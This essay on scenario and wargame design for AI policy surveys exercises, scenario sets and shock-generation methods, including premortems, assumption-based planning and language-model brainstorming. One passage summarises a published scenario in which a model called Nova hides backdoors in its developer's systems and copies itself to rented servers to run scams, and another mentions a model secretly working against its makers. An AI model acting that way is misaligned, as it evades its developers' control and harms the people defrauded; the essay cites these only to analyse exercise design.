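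Some storylines seem to reflect the players' own assumptions. In the games, China was usually more responsible and predictable about AI safety than the United States, but the players were mostly American and European, and many felt less comfortable playing Chinese roles. Players also resisted a future in which one company becomes rich enough to control everything, despite precedents such as the East India Company. Players' assumptions can keep a plausible shock out of an exercise without anyone deciding to exclude it.

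Many players were already worried about AI safety when they came to the game, yet they released the most advanced systems without delay. If they had simply been acting on their beliefs, at least a few teams should have waited. The rules of the game probably influenced them more. A team may gain little by holding back on its last turn, and if it breaks a treaty then, there is no later turn in which it could face the consequences.

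On this evidence, the rules explain much of the government's slowness and the reckless endings, while the players' assumptions probably shaped the portrayal of China. Theft is harder to explain, because real espionage, the scoring and the players' reading could all have encouraged it. Its frequency in these games is therefore not a reliable estimate of how likely it is in reality.

### A comparison that would separate the causes

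Existing records could give a rough first indication of whether the facilitator affects the storylines. The study lists 43 games, 33 of which had a single facilitator. Avin ran 12 of these, Gruetzemacher 11 and Fox 10. Someone who had never run the game could count the storylines in each facilitator's games. If Taiwan crises were common under one facilitator and rare under another, the facilitator would be part of the explanation. But with 17 completed forms, only a large difference would show up, and it could also reflect the different kinds of clients the three ran games for.

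New games would give a clearer answer if the organisers changed one thing at a time. They could test the influence of people by keeping the rules and bringing in players and facilitators with no ties to the AI safety community, such as Indian diplomats or Brazilian trade officials. They could test the rules by keeping the usual kind of player but removing cyber power from the ways to win, adding the European Union as a team, or hiding which turn will be the last. Readers who did not know which version had been played would then record what happened in each game.

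Suppose the organisers ran ten games of each version. If theft occurred in nine of the usual games but only three of the altered ones, chance would be an unlikely explanation. A fall from nine to seven would prove very little. If theft remained common under new rules and with new people, there would be a stronger case that real conditions make it likely, though the cause could also be the news and spy films that people everywhere see. Gruetzemacher and colleagues have called for other teams to develop and run their own games so that researchers can compare the lessons.

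Avin and colleagues had an easier way to widen the range within a single game. They advised players to choose, about one time in ten, an action they thought had only a 10% chance of being taken. This allows some unusual choices without filling the game with them.

### Twelve attacks and three natural disasters

The sponsor of an exercise may narrow the range of shocks before any players arrive. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government drew up 15 National Planning Scenarios to guide emergency planning nationwide. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 2005 that 12 of them were terrorist attacks. *National Planning Scenarios* (2006) lists four chemical attacks, four biological attacks, one nuclear attack, one radiological attack, one conventional bombing and one cyberattack. The other three scenarios are an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic.

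Some state and local officials and outside experts told GAO that they doubted that the scenarios were plausible and questioned the number of attacks. The Department of Homeland Security replied that it had wanted the smallest set of credible scenarios that would cover everything responders might have to do, and had not tried to rank events by risk. It therefore left out events that already had well-tested responses and events whose demands another scenario covered. This ruled out floods, the country's most frequent natural disaster, along with industrial and transport accidents.

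This reasoning is partly sensible, because people gain little from rehearsing what they already do well. But it explains why floods are missing better than it explains why there are four chemical attacks. One of these is an explosion at a chlorine tank, and an accident could release the same gas. Calling the event an attack adds a criminal investigation and suits a department founded to prevent terrorism.

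The choice of scenarios mattered because planners built on it. They listed more than 1,600 tasks that the 15 scenarios would require, picked out about 300 critical ones, and derived 36 capabilities that the country should have. National exercises were also based on the scenarios, so that agencies practising the same type of event would start from the same assumptions. This made their results easier to compare, but it also meant that agencies across the country shared the same blind spots.

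*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that the emphasis on terrorism skewed the list of capabilities. The paper doesn't measure the effect, and GAO's review suggests that the effect was limited because the planners defined capabilities in general terms. For example, a system for giving medicine to a whole city helps in a flu pandemic as well as after an anthrax attack. The skew would do the most harm where a natural disaster or accident requires a capability that no attack requires.

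### Rehearsing the day after an AI catastrophe

AI companies also run exercises, and they have their own interests. Curi (2026) reported in an October Axios article, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately rehearsing for the public and political revolt that might follow an AI catastrophe. They thought the catastrophe would most likely be a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months.

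According to Curi, the planning included imagining worst cases but focused mainly on educating members of Congress. The executives knew regulation could not pass at the time, and they wanted to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after a worst case happened. A sudden, visible attack suits that purpose because it would force Congress to act and the companies to respond. If AI advice gradually led thousands of small firms to take on bad debts, the total harm might also be large, but there would be no obvious "day after" to rehearse.

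Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, objects that the companies are repeating an old story from American cybersecurity policy, in which disaster is inevitable, the public will panic, and Washington will act only afterwards unless fear prompts it to act sooner. Reporters then treat the worries of important people as evidence that the threat is real.

Lawson traces the phrase "the day after" to *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched in 1983. RAND later turned the phrase into a method for planning exercises and applied it to cyberspace in the 1990s. In a 1996 study, RAND imagined a crisis in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Lawson points out that thirty years later the United States is at war with Iran, and that cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses. Lawson sees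 such exercises as a form of marketing, aimed at Congress in the case of the AI companies.

The best reply starts from Lawson's concession that planning for uncertain events is worthwhile. OpenAI told Axios that its exercises cover a range of scenarios and that these "are not treated as inevitable". Even if the attack never comes, a rehearsal may reveal that nobody on duty at night has the authority to switch a model off. Past false alarms are also a poor guide to future risk if AI has made attacks easier to carry out. Curi describes a recent campaign against South Korean financial organisations in which a single hacker allegedly used AI tools to steal data from tens of thousands of bank customers.

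This reply is a better defense of rehearsal in general than of choosing a cyberattack. Stealing customer records is very different from cutting off a country's water. And if the companies' main activity is educating Congress, Lawson's reading fits it better than OpenAI's does. Still, a story can be true even if a company benefits from telling it, and Lawson's account of the companies' exercises relies on the same Axios article. More detail about the exercises could settle whose reading is right. If they are meant to prepare the company, some should involve no cyberattack, some should begin with the company's own mistake, and staff should identify procedures to change.

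### Published scenarios and their shared advisers

Written scenarios have no dice or players, so one might expect them to cover a wider range of events than games do. One of the broadest sets is *The future of AI*, which the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, finished in April 2025. It contains five scenarios with two endings each, from a world where AI progress stalls to one where it runs out of control. Its events can be compared with those that came up in Intelligence Rising and the free-form games before it.

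| Event | Free-form games, 2017–2019 | Intelligence Rising, 2020–2024 | CFG, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of models or research secrets | Espionage came up | Among the most common events | A foreign state fails to steal a model, but two researchers give up secrets under blackmail |
| Cyberattacks | AI-based cyber capabilities came up | Often decisive late in the game | Criminals use an open model for a wave of ransomware |
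| Loss of chip supply | Hardware supply came up | Taiwan crises common, seldom decisive | Invasion of Taiwan in one ending |
| International agreement | Came up | Rare, usually with a defection | A licensing treaty in one ending, a failing pause in another |
| Model escapes its developer | Not listed | Not among the recurring storylines | A model copies itself to rented servers |
| Collapse of AI investment | Not listed | Not among the recurring storylines | AI shares plunge after a disappointing training run |
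| Public rejection of AI | Unrest and new social movements came up | AI dominated US elections in only a few games, near the end | Protests, and millions of people who avoid AI |

Both papers report only a selection of events, so an event missing from the game columns may still have happened. But the overlap in the first four rows is striking. *AI 2027* fits the pattern too. In that story, Chinese spies steal the leading American company's model, and a later American model secretly works against its makers.

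CFG handles some of these events in an original way. In its most detailed incident, a model called Nova hides backdoors in its developer's systems while helping engineers improve their security. Months later, a user tells it to make quick money from cryptocurrency. Nova uses a backdoor to copy itself to rented servers, and the copies collect about $140,000, mainly through scams, before the company and the US military shut them down. Although the sum is small, governments respond with a summit and a new research institute. Few writers would think of using such a small theft as a world-changing shock, and it is more interesting than another blackout.

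The gaps in the set come partly from its method. CFG started from nine yes-or-no drivers, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, and discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It left out worlds where powerful open models are available and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because it considered misuse more relevant to policy, not because it thought such worlds unlikely. A policymaker who reads only this set may conclude that powerful open models always lead to large-scale misuse.

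CFG also ruled out an arms race between the United States and China unless AI research is automated, reasoning that governments would not otherwise give AI such high priority. That is debatable, since governments can start a costly race because of a mistaken belief about what a rival is building.

CFG's longer list of drivers included a Taiwan crisis, a world recession and a public backlash. CFG left them out of the final nine because it saw them mainly as causes of other changes, though some reappear as events in particular stories. The invasion of Taiwan occurs in an ending called "Hot War", but not in the story where AI progress has stalled. An invasion would cut off chips there too, and governments might respond very differently if they no longer believed that AI would determine who was stronger. Moving a familiar shock into an unfamiliar story is an easy way to learn something new from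 it.

CFG chose not to explore everyday disruptions or changes within single industries. Ordinary breakdowns are also missing from the recurring storylines of Intelligence Rising, where teams could not play a hospital or a payments company. Leaving these out may matter more than leaving out any exotic catastrophe, since officials are likely to face many small failures before a large one.

The scenario writers also talked to one another. CFG sent drafts to 20 experts and published their names, which shows some of these connections.

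| People or project | Connection with CFG's scenarios |
|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project (*AI 2027*) | Advised on the drafts. CFG also used *AI 2027*'s projections of computing power as an upper bound |
| Duncan Cass-Beggs, Matthew da Mota and Akash Wasil, Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) | Advised on the drafts |
| Jeff Alstott, RAND | Advised on the drafts. CFG also took ideas from a RAND study of emerging technology |
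| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, University of Cambridge | Advised on the drafts. Works at a research centre where Avin also has a post |
| Convergence Analysis, a research organisation | Advised on the drafts and founded a study group where scenario writers criticised one another's work |
| UK government scenarios for 2030 | Same method of combining drivers. CFG took this as support for its choice |

CIGI is the Canadian think tank that worked on an AI scenario exercise with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister. Its staff, the *AI 2027* team and a RAND researcher all commented on a set of scenarios that readers might otherwise take for an independent view. If these organisations agree that a stolen model is a leading danger, that is weaker evidence than agreement among teams that had never met. However, the list of commenters doesn't show who persuaded whom,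 and people who work on a small subject can hardly avoid meeting one another.

Writers can also inherit a narrow range from the literature. Mengesha and colleagues, who criticise the terrorism scenarios, built their own library of AI crises from four types of threat that earlier work had singled out: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. They varied the scenarios carefully within each type, and chose the more severe where several would fit, but varying scenarios within these four types cannot produce a financial crash. They also compared their crises with the five worlds in the British government's *AI Scenarios 2030*. Every crisis could occur in at least two of the worlds, but most suited "Take-off" better than "Slow Burn", so a government that expects slow progress would find fewer relevant crises in the library.

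Consultation can also widen the range. CFG at first assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict. Its advisers suggested that rival powers might instead settle into a long, wary stand-off, and CFG wrote both endings. Designers could get more such suggestions by asking advisers for their own lists of shocks before showing them a draft, which might anchor their thinking.

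## Finding candidate shocks

If a designer asks colleagues for a list of shocks, most will write down events from the news and other people's scenarios. Several methods can produce a longer and less familiar list. Some draw on catalogues, small signs of change or past accidents, while others start from the plan that the exercise is supposed to test. It is best to write down all the ideas first, even the silly ones, and rank and select them later.

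### Catalogues of wild cards

The quickest way to find candidate shocks is to borrow from people who collect wild cards. According to Hauptman and Steinmüller's *Surprising Scenarios* (2018), three organisations in France, Denmark and the United States introduced the concept in 1992, mainly for business planning. The American futurist John Petersen then applied it more widely in *Out of the Blue*. In KurzweilAI's *Wild Cards* (2001), adapted from that book, Petersen limits the term to events that are global, fast, potentially disruptive and beyond the control of any single institution. Petersen's examples include a worldwide epidemic, unlimited clean energy and contact with a non-human intelligence.

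Other catalogues are just as mixed. *Wenn das Unwahrscheinliche eintritt* ("When the Improbable Happens"; Steinmüller and Steinmüller, 2004) describes 55 wild cards, including a world financial crash, a blackout and the end of Moore's law (the long trend towards denser computer chips), but also universal telepathy. Between 2008 and 2011, the EU-funded iKNOW project gathered a larger collection, which grew to more than a thousand wild cards and early signs of them. In one wild card, humanity comes to depend on fuel made from algae, and then an airborne disease kills the algae. A designer can turn such an entry into a usable AI shock by keeping its structure. For example, the algae could become one AI model that most hospitals and banks rely on, and the disease could become a flaw that forces the model's maker to withdraw it.

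A catalogue takes an afternoon to read and includes welcome surprises, which can upset a plan as much as disasters can. But it favours huge, sudden events, so a four-month delay in a chip delivery would fail most of Petersen's tests. Catalogues also become dated. Petersen (2009) remarked in *How "Wild Cards" May Reshape Our Future* that a few of the book's wild cards "no longer appear so wild", among them a stock-market crash and terrorism that overwhelms government defences. That shows some foresight, but a fair test of the catalogue would also count the entries that remain as wild as ever. The iKNOW team surveyed experts, who thought policymakers were badly prepared even for wild cards with very serious effects. Their answers suggest that policymakers neglect such events, but do not show how many useful ones a catalogue contains.

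### Weak signals

In the 1970s the management scholar Igor Ansoff urged companies to act on *weak signals*, early and ambiguous hints of change, instead of waiting for the change to become obvious. The futurist Elina Hiltunen later argued that many supposed wild cards are gradual changes that people failed to notice. On this view, a designer can find future shocks by collecting weak signals now.

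Designers can find candidate shocks in documents that few AI researchers would read, such as insurance policies. For example, an insurer might add a clause that excludes damage caused by AI agents. The designer records the clause and its date, then asks what large event it might precede. If every insurer added the same clause in one month, hospitals might have to switch off their AI systems overnight because they could no longer insure them.

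Hauptman and Steinmüller warn that people easily read their own preconceptions into a signal. Someone who fears a machine takeover may see the insurer's clause as evidence that AI systems are getting out of control, while a lawyer sees only a fear of lawsuits. A designer can use these differences by giving several people the same signal and asking each to write an event separately. Scanning needs regular readers in different fields, and it finds events that build up slowly but will miss sudden ones such as an earthquake.

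There is little evidence about which sources work best. The iKNOW team searched science fiction as well as more conventional material, and Hauptman and Steinmüller report that the ideas from fiction were of similar quality. This is an impression from people who worked on the subject, but it suggests that novels can be a useful source for scenario designers.

### Past events and near misses

A designer can also take an event from another field, keep its mechanism and change the setting. In a bank run, customers withdraw their money because they expect the bank to fail, and the withdrawals make it fail. An AI company's business customers could do something similar by moving to a rival after a rumour that the company cannot pay for its computers. This requires someone who understands how the original event worked, since a superficial likeness will produce a silly scenario.

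History is especially useful for finding shocks in which people resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises two accounts of gradual AI catastrophe for depicting a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Scenario writers could base shocks for such a story on past strikes, boycotts and campaigns against new machines.

Near misses are another kind of past event to consider, because they could easily have ended much worse. Lloyd's *What if?* gives the example of an airliner pilot who pulled up at the last second while descending into San Francisco. In *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events*, Gordon Woo, who models catastrophes for insurers, describes a procedure for imagining these worse outcomes. A group picks a real event, and one person suggests a change that would have made the loss slightly worse, perhaps by 10%. The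 next person makes it worse again, and anyone without a suggestion passes. They stop when nobody can think of another credible step.

Woo shows how the procedure could have identified the September 2001 attacks as a possibility. In October 1999 an EgyptAir pilot deliberately crashed an airliner into the Atlantic after taking off from New York. The crash would have been worse if the plane had come down near the coast and killed people in boats, worse still if it had hit Queens, and worst if the pilot had turned back and flown into a Manhattan skyscraper. According to an aide, Osama bin Laden thought of this last possibility when he heard about the crash.

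The example is less impressive than it looks, because Woo knew which disaster to look for. A group starting from the same crash in 1999 could have arrived at dozens of other disasters. Woo and Johnson similarly argue in *Stochastic Modeling of Possible Pasts to Illuminate Future Risk* that imagining a worse version of the MERS coronavirus in 2015 would have prepared the world better for COVID-19. Neither case shows how often people reach the right event without already knowing it. A group tried the procedure for the first time in 2019, at a workshop in Singapore with 28 participants, but they too worked on past disasters, including an earthquake in Ecuador. They used the helpful trick of removing something that went right, asking how much worse the rescue would have gone if the government had not called in the army.

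The method suits AI because small incidents are more common than large ones. For example, the alleged AI-assisted theft of South Korean bank customers' data would have been worse if the hacker had also altered some account balances. It would have been worse again if the banks could not tell which balances were wrong and stopped all payments for a weekend, and worse still if banks in six other countries had used the same software. These three changes turn a data theft into an international payments freeze. Because the method starts from incidents that somebody noticed, it will tend to miss harms with no precedent.

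### Imagining that the plan has failed

A *premortem* starts from the sponsor's plan. Collins's *The premortem* describes the version popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein. The leader explains the plan and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Team members work alone to write down every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would normally leave out to be polite. They then take turns reading out one reason each until they have shared them all.

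A designer has to turn these reasons into events, because participants cannot respond at a particular moment to a condition such as "the regulator lacked skilled staff". If the regulator's ten best engineers resign in the same week to join an AI company, participants have to decide immediately what to do.

Researchers have tested this method more directly than any of the others, though people sometimes exaggerate the results. Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. Collins points out that participants in the 1989 experiment behind that figure gave about 30% more reasons, and that the researchers did not check whether those reasons were any good.

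Gallop and colleagues checked this in a later experiment. They divided 101 experienced managers and engineers into small teams and gave them 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new type of fuse to a torpedo. Some teams brainstormed and others held a premortem. A panel judged the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and they were better at identifying the unexpected problems that had struck the real project behind the exercise. Designers of shocks face a similar task, although an AI policy can fail in a wider range of ways than an engineering project.

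Comparisons between the premortem and a simpler instruction to imagine the worst case are less clear. In Peabody's *Improving Planning* (2017), 72 people gave similar numbers of reasons under the two methods, but different kinds. In a further experiment with 82 people, the premortem produced more reasons. A designer with enough time could therefore benefit from using both. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) found in a study of 53 students that the premortem also made people less confident in a plan. This may help when a sponsor is sure that nothing can go wrong.

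Premortems are good for finding practical problems that someone on the team already half knows about. In one of Klein's cases, a previously silent team member revealed that a program would run too slowly on the laptops soldiers used in the field. A team is less likely to name a cause outside its members' experience.

### Assumption-based planning

A more systematic way to attack a plan is to examine what it relies on. RAND researchers developed this approach for the US Army and described it in Dewar, Builder and colleagues' *Assumption-Based Planning* (1993). They define an assumption as a statement about the future that underlies an organisation's plans. An assumption is important if the organisation would have to change those plans significantly if the assumption proved false. Dewar's 2002 book of the same name calls such an assumption "load-bearing". An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible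 event could make it false within the period the plan covers.

Heavy spending on an assumption does not make it important under this definition. The Army's plans assumed that it would fight alongside other nations' forces, and it had spent a great deal preparing to do so. But this assumption was not load-bearing, because the Army's operations would stay much the same if it had to fight alone. The assumption that American long-range weapons would work was load-bearing, because the plan would be in serious trouble if they did not.

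A plan's unwritten assumptions tend to be more useful than its written ones. To find them, Dewar and colleagues ask what would have to be true for each choice in the plan to make sense. An army that emphasises attack over defence, for example, must believe that attacking will bring some advantage. They also look for missing fallbacks, since planners who never discuss what to do if a weapon fails are probably assuming that it will work. They and the Army plan's developers agreed on 23 assumptions, eight of which were unwritten.

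The next step is to find events that could break the assumptions, and outsiders may be better at this than insiders. The RAND team asked 16 colleagues, nearly half of them serving officers, to imagine they had been asleep for 30 years. They had to guess what the Army now did, but could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world. Their questions showed which changes they thought would matter. Some colleagues asked whether the United Nations had acquired a serious military force, which would threaten the assumption that the US Army was needed to keep the world stable. The team matched questions with assumptions and developed four of the pairs into full scenarios.

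One assumption can fail in several ways. The Army had long assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. An enemy could have overrun Europe, the Europeans could have asked the Americans to leave, or American voters could have demanded that the troops come home. Instead, the Soviet threat disappeared, which few people had thought the most plausible cause. For each assumption, a designer should therefore list several possible causes of failure before choosing one.

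### Breaking an AI policy

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has described a policy that suits this method. In a scenario it was writing, the United States and China agree to pause AI development before either has an AI that outperforms the best human programmers. Each country needs a way to check that the other is complying, so the US government first pays for a crash programme to develop the technology. The table breaks eight assumptions behind a simplified version of this plan, over a three-year planning period.

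| What the plan relies on | Event that breaks it | Where it begins |
|---|---|---|
| Training a leading model takes large data centres that inspectors can find | A university team publishes a method that cuts the cost a hundredfold and works on small, scattered computers | AI research |
| Models stop improving when training stops | Engineers make a two-year-old model far more capable by changing only how it uses other software | AI industry |
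| The US government can order companies to stop | A court rules that the president needs a new law, and Congress is deadlocked | Courts |
| Other disputes will not spoil the agreement | Two warships collide in the South China Sea, 40 sailors die, and China expels the inspectors | Armed forces |
| AI companies can survive without a new model to sell | Lenders refuse to refinance data centres, and a leading company goes bankrupt | Credit markets |
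| No third country can catch up | A Gulf government buys the bankrupt company's chips and hires 200 of its researchers | Foreign government |
| Nothing will make a stronger model seem urgent | A new epidemic spreads, and vaccine makers ask for an exemption | Public health |
| Monitoring never stops for long | A solar storm cuts satellite links and power, and nobody can check the data centres for nine days | Nature |

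Six of the eight events begin outside the AI industry, and scenarios of AI progress easily leave such events out. Jedlička cites a model of self-improving AI whose creators admit that it assumes "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources. The method includes outside events because a policy depends on courts, lenders and navies even if the people who wrote it didn't consider them.

The bankruptcy is an especially useful example because the pause itself makes it more likely. Dewar warns that a plan can create new weaknesses while solving an old problem. A firm that borrows to modernise its factory, for instance, begins to depend on stable interest rates. Here, a policy meant to make AI safer could end with the chips going to a government that never signed the agreement.

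The theft of a model's weights is a common shock in AI exercises, but it is not in the table because the pause as described does not rely on one country keeping its lead over the other. It would belong there if the plan did. If nobody can name an assumption that a familiar shock would break, the shock is probably there out of habit.

The method needs a definite plan, so it would not help an exercise about how AI might change Europe until somebody proposed a policy. It also takes time, and it can miss assumptions that the planners and the outsiders share. The evidence about how much it finds comes mostly from its developers. Dewar reports that a typical application finds at least one or two unstated assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. For example, a manufacturer was planning in late 2000 as if the economic boom would continue, and the market turned down before the company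 had fully considered the alternative. But nobody has counted what another method would have found. Dewar and colleagues concede that following a single plan over time cannot prove that the method works, unless planners also develop a competing plan in parallel. An easier test would be to give the same AI policy to twenty teams, have half hold a premortem and half list assumptions, and ask independent judges to compare the events they found.

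### Running a policy through a detailed future

The AI Futures Project recommends a related test in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. Someone who proposes a policy should write a plausible, detailed story in which it makes the world better. At each stage, the writer asks what happens next and whether each government and company is acting in its own best interest, given what the others are doing. If the writer can't find a story in which the policy solves the hard problems, there is good reason to doubt the policy.

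One of its examples is a law that makes AI developers pay for the harm they cause. In *AI 2027*, the leading American company must choose between continuing with a system it does not trust and losing its lead to a Chinese rival only two months behind. The threat of a lawsuit would have little effect on that choice. Supporters of the law could reply that it is meant for other dangers, such as criminal misuse, and the AI Futures Project accepts this. The two sides can then at least argue about which future they expect.

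The test can also generate shocks. Two months into the pause, thousands of researchers have little to do, and their employers still have to pay for the data centres. Some researchers would take jobs abroad, and a company that expected its rivals to cheat would have a reason to cheat too. The test is good at finding events like these, which follow from incentives. It is worse at finding accidents, and it can mislead when leaders act out of pride or confusion.

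Only one success has been reported for this method, although it is a good one. While writing its story about the pause, the AI Futures Project realised that much of the technology for checking compliance did not yet exist, so it added the crash programme earlier in the story and changed its own policy priorities. The main risk is that a detailed future can become an anchor, so the group recommends policies that would also work in many other futures. Listing the plan's assumptions before writing the story would give some protection, because the writer could then see which ones the story never tested.

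### Combinations that look contradictory

Many scenario teams choose two drivers, draw them as the axes of a two-by-two grid, and write a scenario for each of the four boxes. The Strategist's *Wildcard scenarios* (2026) argues that this technique suits slow trends over 10 to 20 years but is of limited value for shorter-term planning.

Postma and Liebl (2005), in *How to improve scenario analysis as a strategic management tool?*, raise a more basic objection to conventional scenario methods, which require each scenario to be consistent and to follow a clear chain of causes. A trend and its opposite often occur together. For example, the public might use AI more every month while also voting for politicians who promise to ban it. A method that places every scenario at one end of an axis, either acceptance or rejection, would leave this combination out.

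The same can happen when a team combines two axes, such as the speed of AI progress and the supply of money for AI companies. Three of the four combinations are easy to describe: fast progress with plenty of money, slow progress with little, and slow progress despite plenty. Fast progress during a funding collapse looks like a mistake, since money buys the computers that make progress possible. A team that insists on consistency may drop this combination or quietly change it to a more sensible one.

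Individual events can be combined into a story in which one causes another. The table includes a training method that cuts costs a hundredfold and lenders refusing to refinance data centres. The method can cause the refusal, because once anyone can train a leading model cheaply, giant data centres lose much of their value and AI companies cannot charge high prices. Investors pull out and the companies dismiss most of their safety staff, while small groups around the world keep producing better models. A government that relies on a few rich companies to control the technology could find this harder to handle than either event alone.

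Postma and Liebl propose several ways to keep such material, including deliberately inconsistent scenarios. After testing three new methods, Ilmola and Rovenskaya (2016) likewise conclude in *Three experiments* that planners should demand less plausibility and study futures that people think improbable. They argue that this produces more varied ideas about the future, but that is not yet evidence that it improves decisions. Some combinations of events are impossible, so a fair compromise is to keep a strange pair as long as somebody can explain how both could happen.

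### Events that nobody can foresee

A list of shocks can't include an event that nobody has imagined, and that event could be the one that matters most. Hauptman and Steinmüller accept this limit and suggest using "proxies", invented events that stand in for the unknown ones.

A proxy can be useful even if its cause is wrong, because many causes have the same consequence. Even if a solar storm never interrupts the monitoring of Chinese and American data centres, a cyberattack, a strike by inspectors or a cause that nobody has thought of could interrupt it for the same nine days. Officials who have rehearsed the storm will have decided how long a gap they can tolerate and how each side could later prove what its computers had been doing. Those answers would help in every case. The Strategist similarly treats wild cards as practice in recovery, not as preparation for the particular event described.

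This works only to the extent that the response depends on the shock's consequence rather than its cause. Nobody is to blame for a solar storm, so the two governments might cooperate to restore the links. But if one of them suspects sabotage, it may resume training before the power is back on. A designer can check by writing the same interruption with two different causes, and keeping both on the list if participants would act differently.

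## Using language models to propose and play out shocks

The methods described so far all take up people's time, whereas a language model such as Claude or GPT can write a hundred candidate shocks in a few minutes. Turn Zero's *The jobs AI can't do in a wargame* (2026), by a wargaming practitioner, says AI can also draft the scenario and injects, play the opposing side and propose rulings. It says people still have to find out what the sponsor really wants to know, choose what to leave out and make the final rulings.

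The risks of using a language model depend on its job. The designer can delete a silly shock that a model proposes, or check its objection to a human draft. But when a model plays a government, or rules on whether an attack succeeded, its text affects everything that happens afterwards, and mistakes are harder to spot.

### Proposing events

To get candidate shocks, a designer describes the policy under test and the baseline to a language model, then asks for events that would break the baseline. The designer should also ask for each event's chain of causes and the decision it would force, and can repeat the request many times or send it to several companies' models. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that models can widen an exercise by writing varied starting scenarios and imitating an adversary's decisions. Whether they do depends on how much their answers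 vary.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to 25 models, including DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and several Qwen models, and collected 50 answers from each model to each request. They used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where unrelated texts score close to 0 and near-identical ones close to 1. When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word. Asking several models may therefore add less variety than a designer expects.

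*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that the scores exaggerate the problem. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and a rough length, so they score about 0.7 even when their ideas are different. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs score above 0.8. But the pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real.

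Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at the ideas themselves, asking 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river. The others included a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. People might well choose the river just as often, but neither study has a human comparison. Schaeffer's team collected a few answers from paid volunteers online but set them aside because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

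Unusual ideas turn up, but a designer may have to read many ordinary ones to find them. Changing the request helps a little. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to consider what most models would write and then do something different, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, but the number of different ideas barely rose. A designer who asks for "unexpected" shocks may likewise get the most common one less often without getting many new ones.

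These experiments collected each answer separately, whereas a model that writes 60 shocks in one list has its earlier entries in context and can avoid at least superficial repetition.

### Counting the kinds of shock in a list

A long list of shocks can look varied just because the details differ. In one entry criminals shut down hospitals in Ohio, in another a foreign state cuts the power in Poland, and in a third activists disable a bank's payments. All three are deliberate attacks that stop a vital service, and officials might make much the same decisions each time.

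A designer can check for this by sorting the shocks by cause and by consequence. Cause matters as well as consequence because participants may respond differently to sabotage than to a solar storm with the same effects. Suppose a model writes 60 shocks and two people sort them as follows.

| Cause | A vital service stops | A powerful model reaches the wrong people | AI companies run out of money |
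|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate attack | 27 | 15 | 0 |
| AI system acts against instructions | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Accident or defect | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Legal or financial trouble | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 60 shocks fill only five of the twelve boxes, and 27 of them are in one box. Schaeffer and colleagues summarise this kind of imbalance with an *effective number* of ideas:

effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

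where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Here the shares are 45%, 25%, 15%, 10% and 5%, which gives an effective number of about 3.9. The list is about as varied as one with four equally common kinds of shock. Doubling its length in the same proportions would leave that number unchanged.

The empty boxes are often more useful than the total, because they suggest what to ask for next. For example, an engineer could put a model's weights on a public server by mistake, a bankrupt company's creditors could sell the weights, or a court could order hospitals to stop using a model overnight. Some boxes may stay empty because nobody can think of a credible event, but somebody should try to fill each one. Software can also force variety, as Polyscene does with a logical planner.

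Letting a model choose the best ten shocks as well requires care. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared them with ratings from models, including some built specifically to judge text. The models' ratings matched the human average less well for answers that people disagreed about. People are likely to disagree about a strange but possible shock, so a model's ranking would be least reliable for some of the events that the designer most needs to consider.

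### Challenging a human draft

A model can also look for weaknesses in what people have already written. *A Faster Way to Build Future Scenarios* (Ramírez, Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes how two companies did this. Ramírez and Lang run scenario programmes at Oxford, and their co-authors are managers at the companies. The method starts from the "ghost scenario", the future that a company's current strategy takes for granted, often without anyone having written it down. Planners list its assumptions, pick the few that matter most to senior managers, and build scenarios in which those assumptions fail.

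Unum, a British provider of employee benefits, identified its assumptions by surveying and interviewing its executives. Its team told a model to act as an expert scenario planner and give arguments for and against an assumption, with links to sources. Staff then read those sources themselves. At a workshop, they gave groups of colleagues cards describing developments that contradicted the company's expectations, such as AI displacing jobs on a large scale, and asked them to work out a chain of events leading to 2040. A model turned the results into stories only after the team had refined them.

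Fazer, a Finnish food company, asked a language model for a second opinion on its scenarios, including reasons each future might be implausible. It also had outside experts review the descriptions. The company had treated climate change mainly as a matter of cutting emissions, but one of the new scenarios made managers consider what would happen to their crops if efforts to cut them failed.

Ramírez and colleagues estimate that AI halved the time needed to produce the written scenarios and videos at Fazer and cut it by 40% at Unum. These estimates come from the participants themselves and cover only the writing-up. Neither company had a second team do the same work without a model, so the cases do not show that the model found better challenges than people would have. The cases illustrate a sensible division of labour, in which people supply the assumptions and check the evidence.

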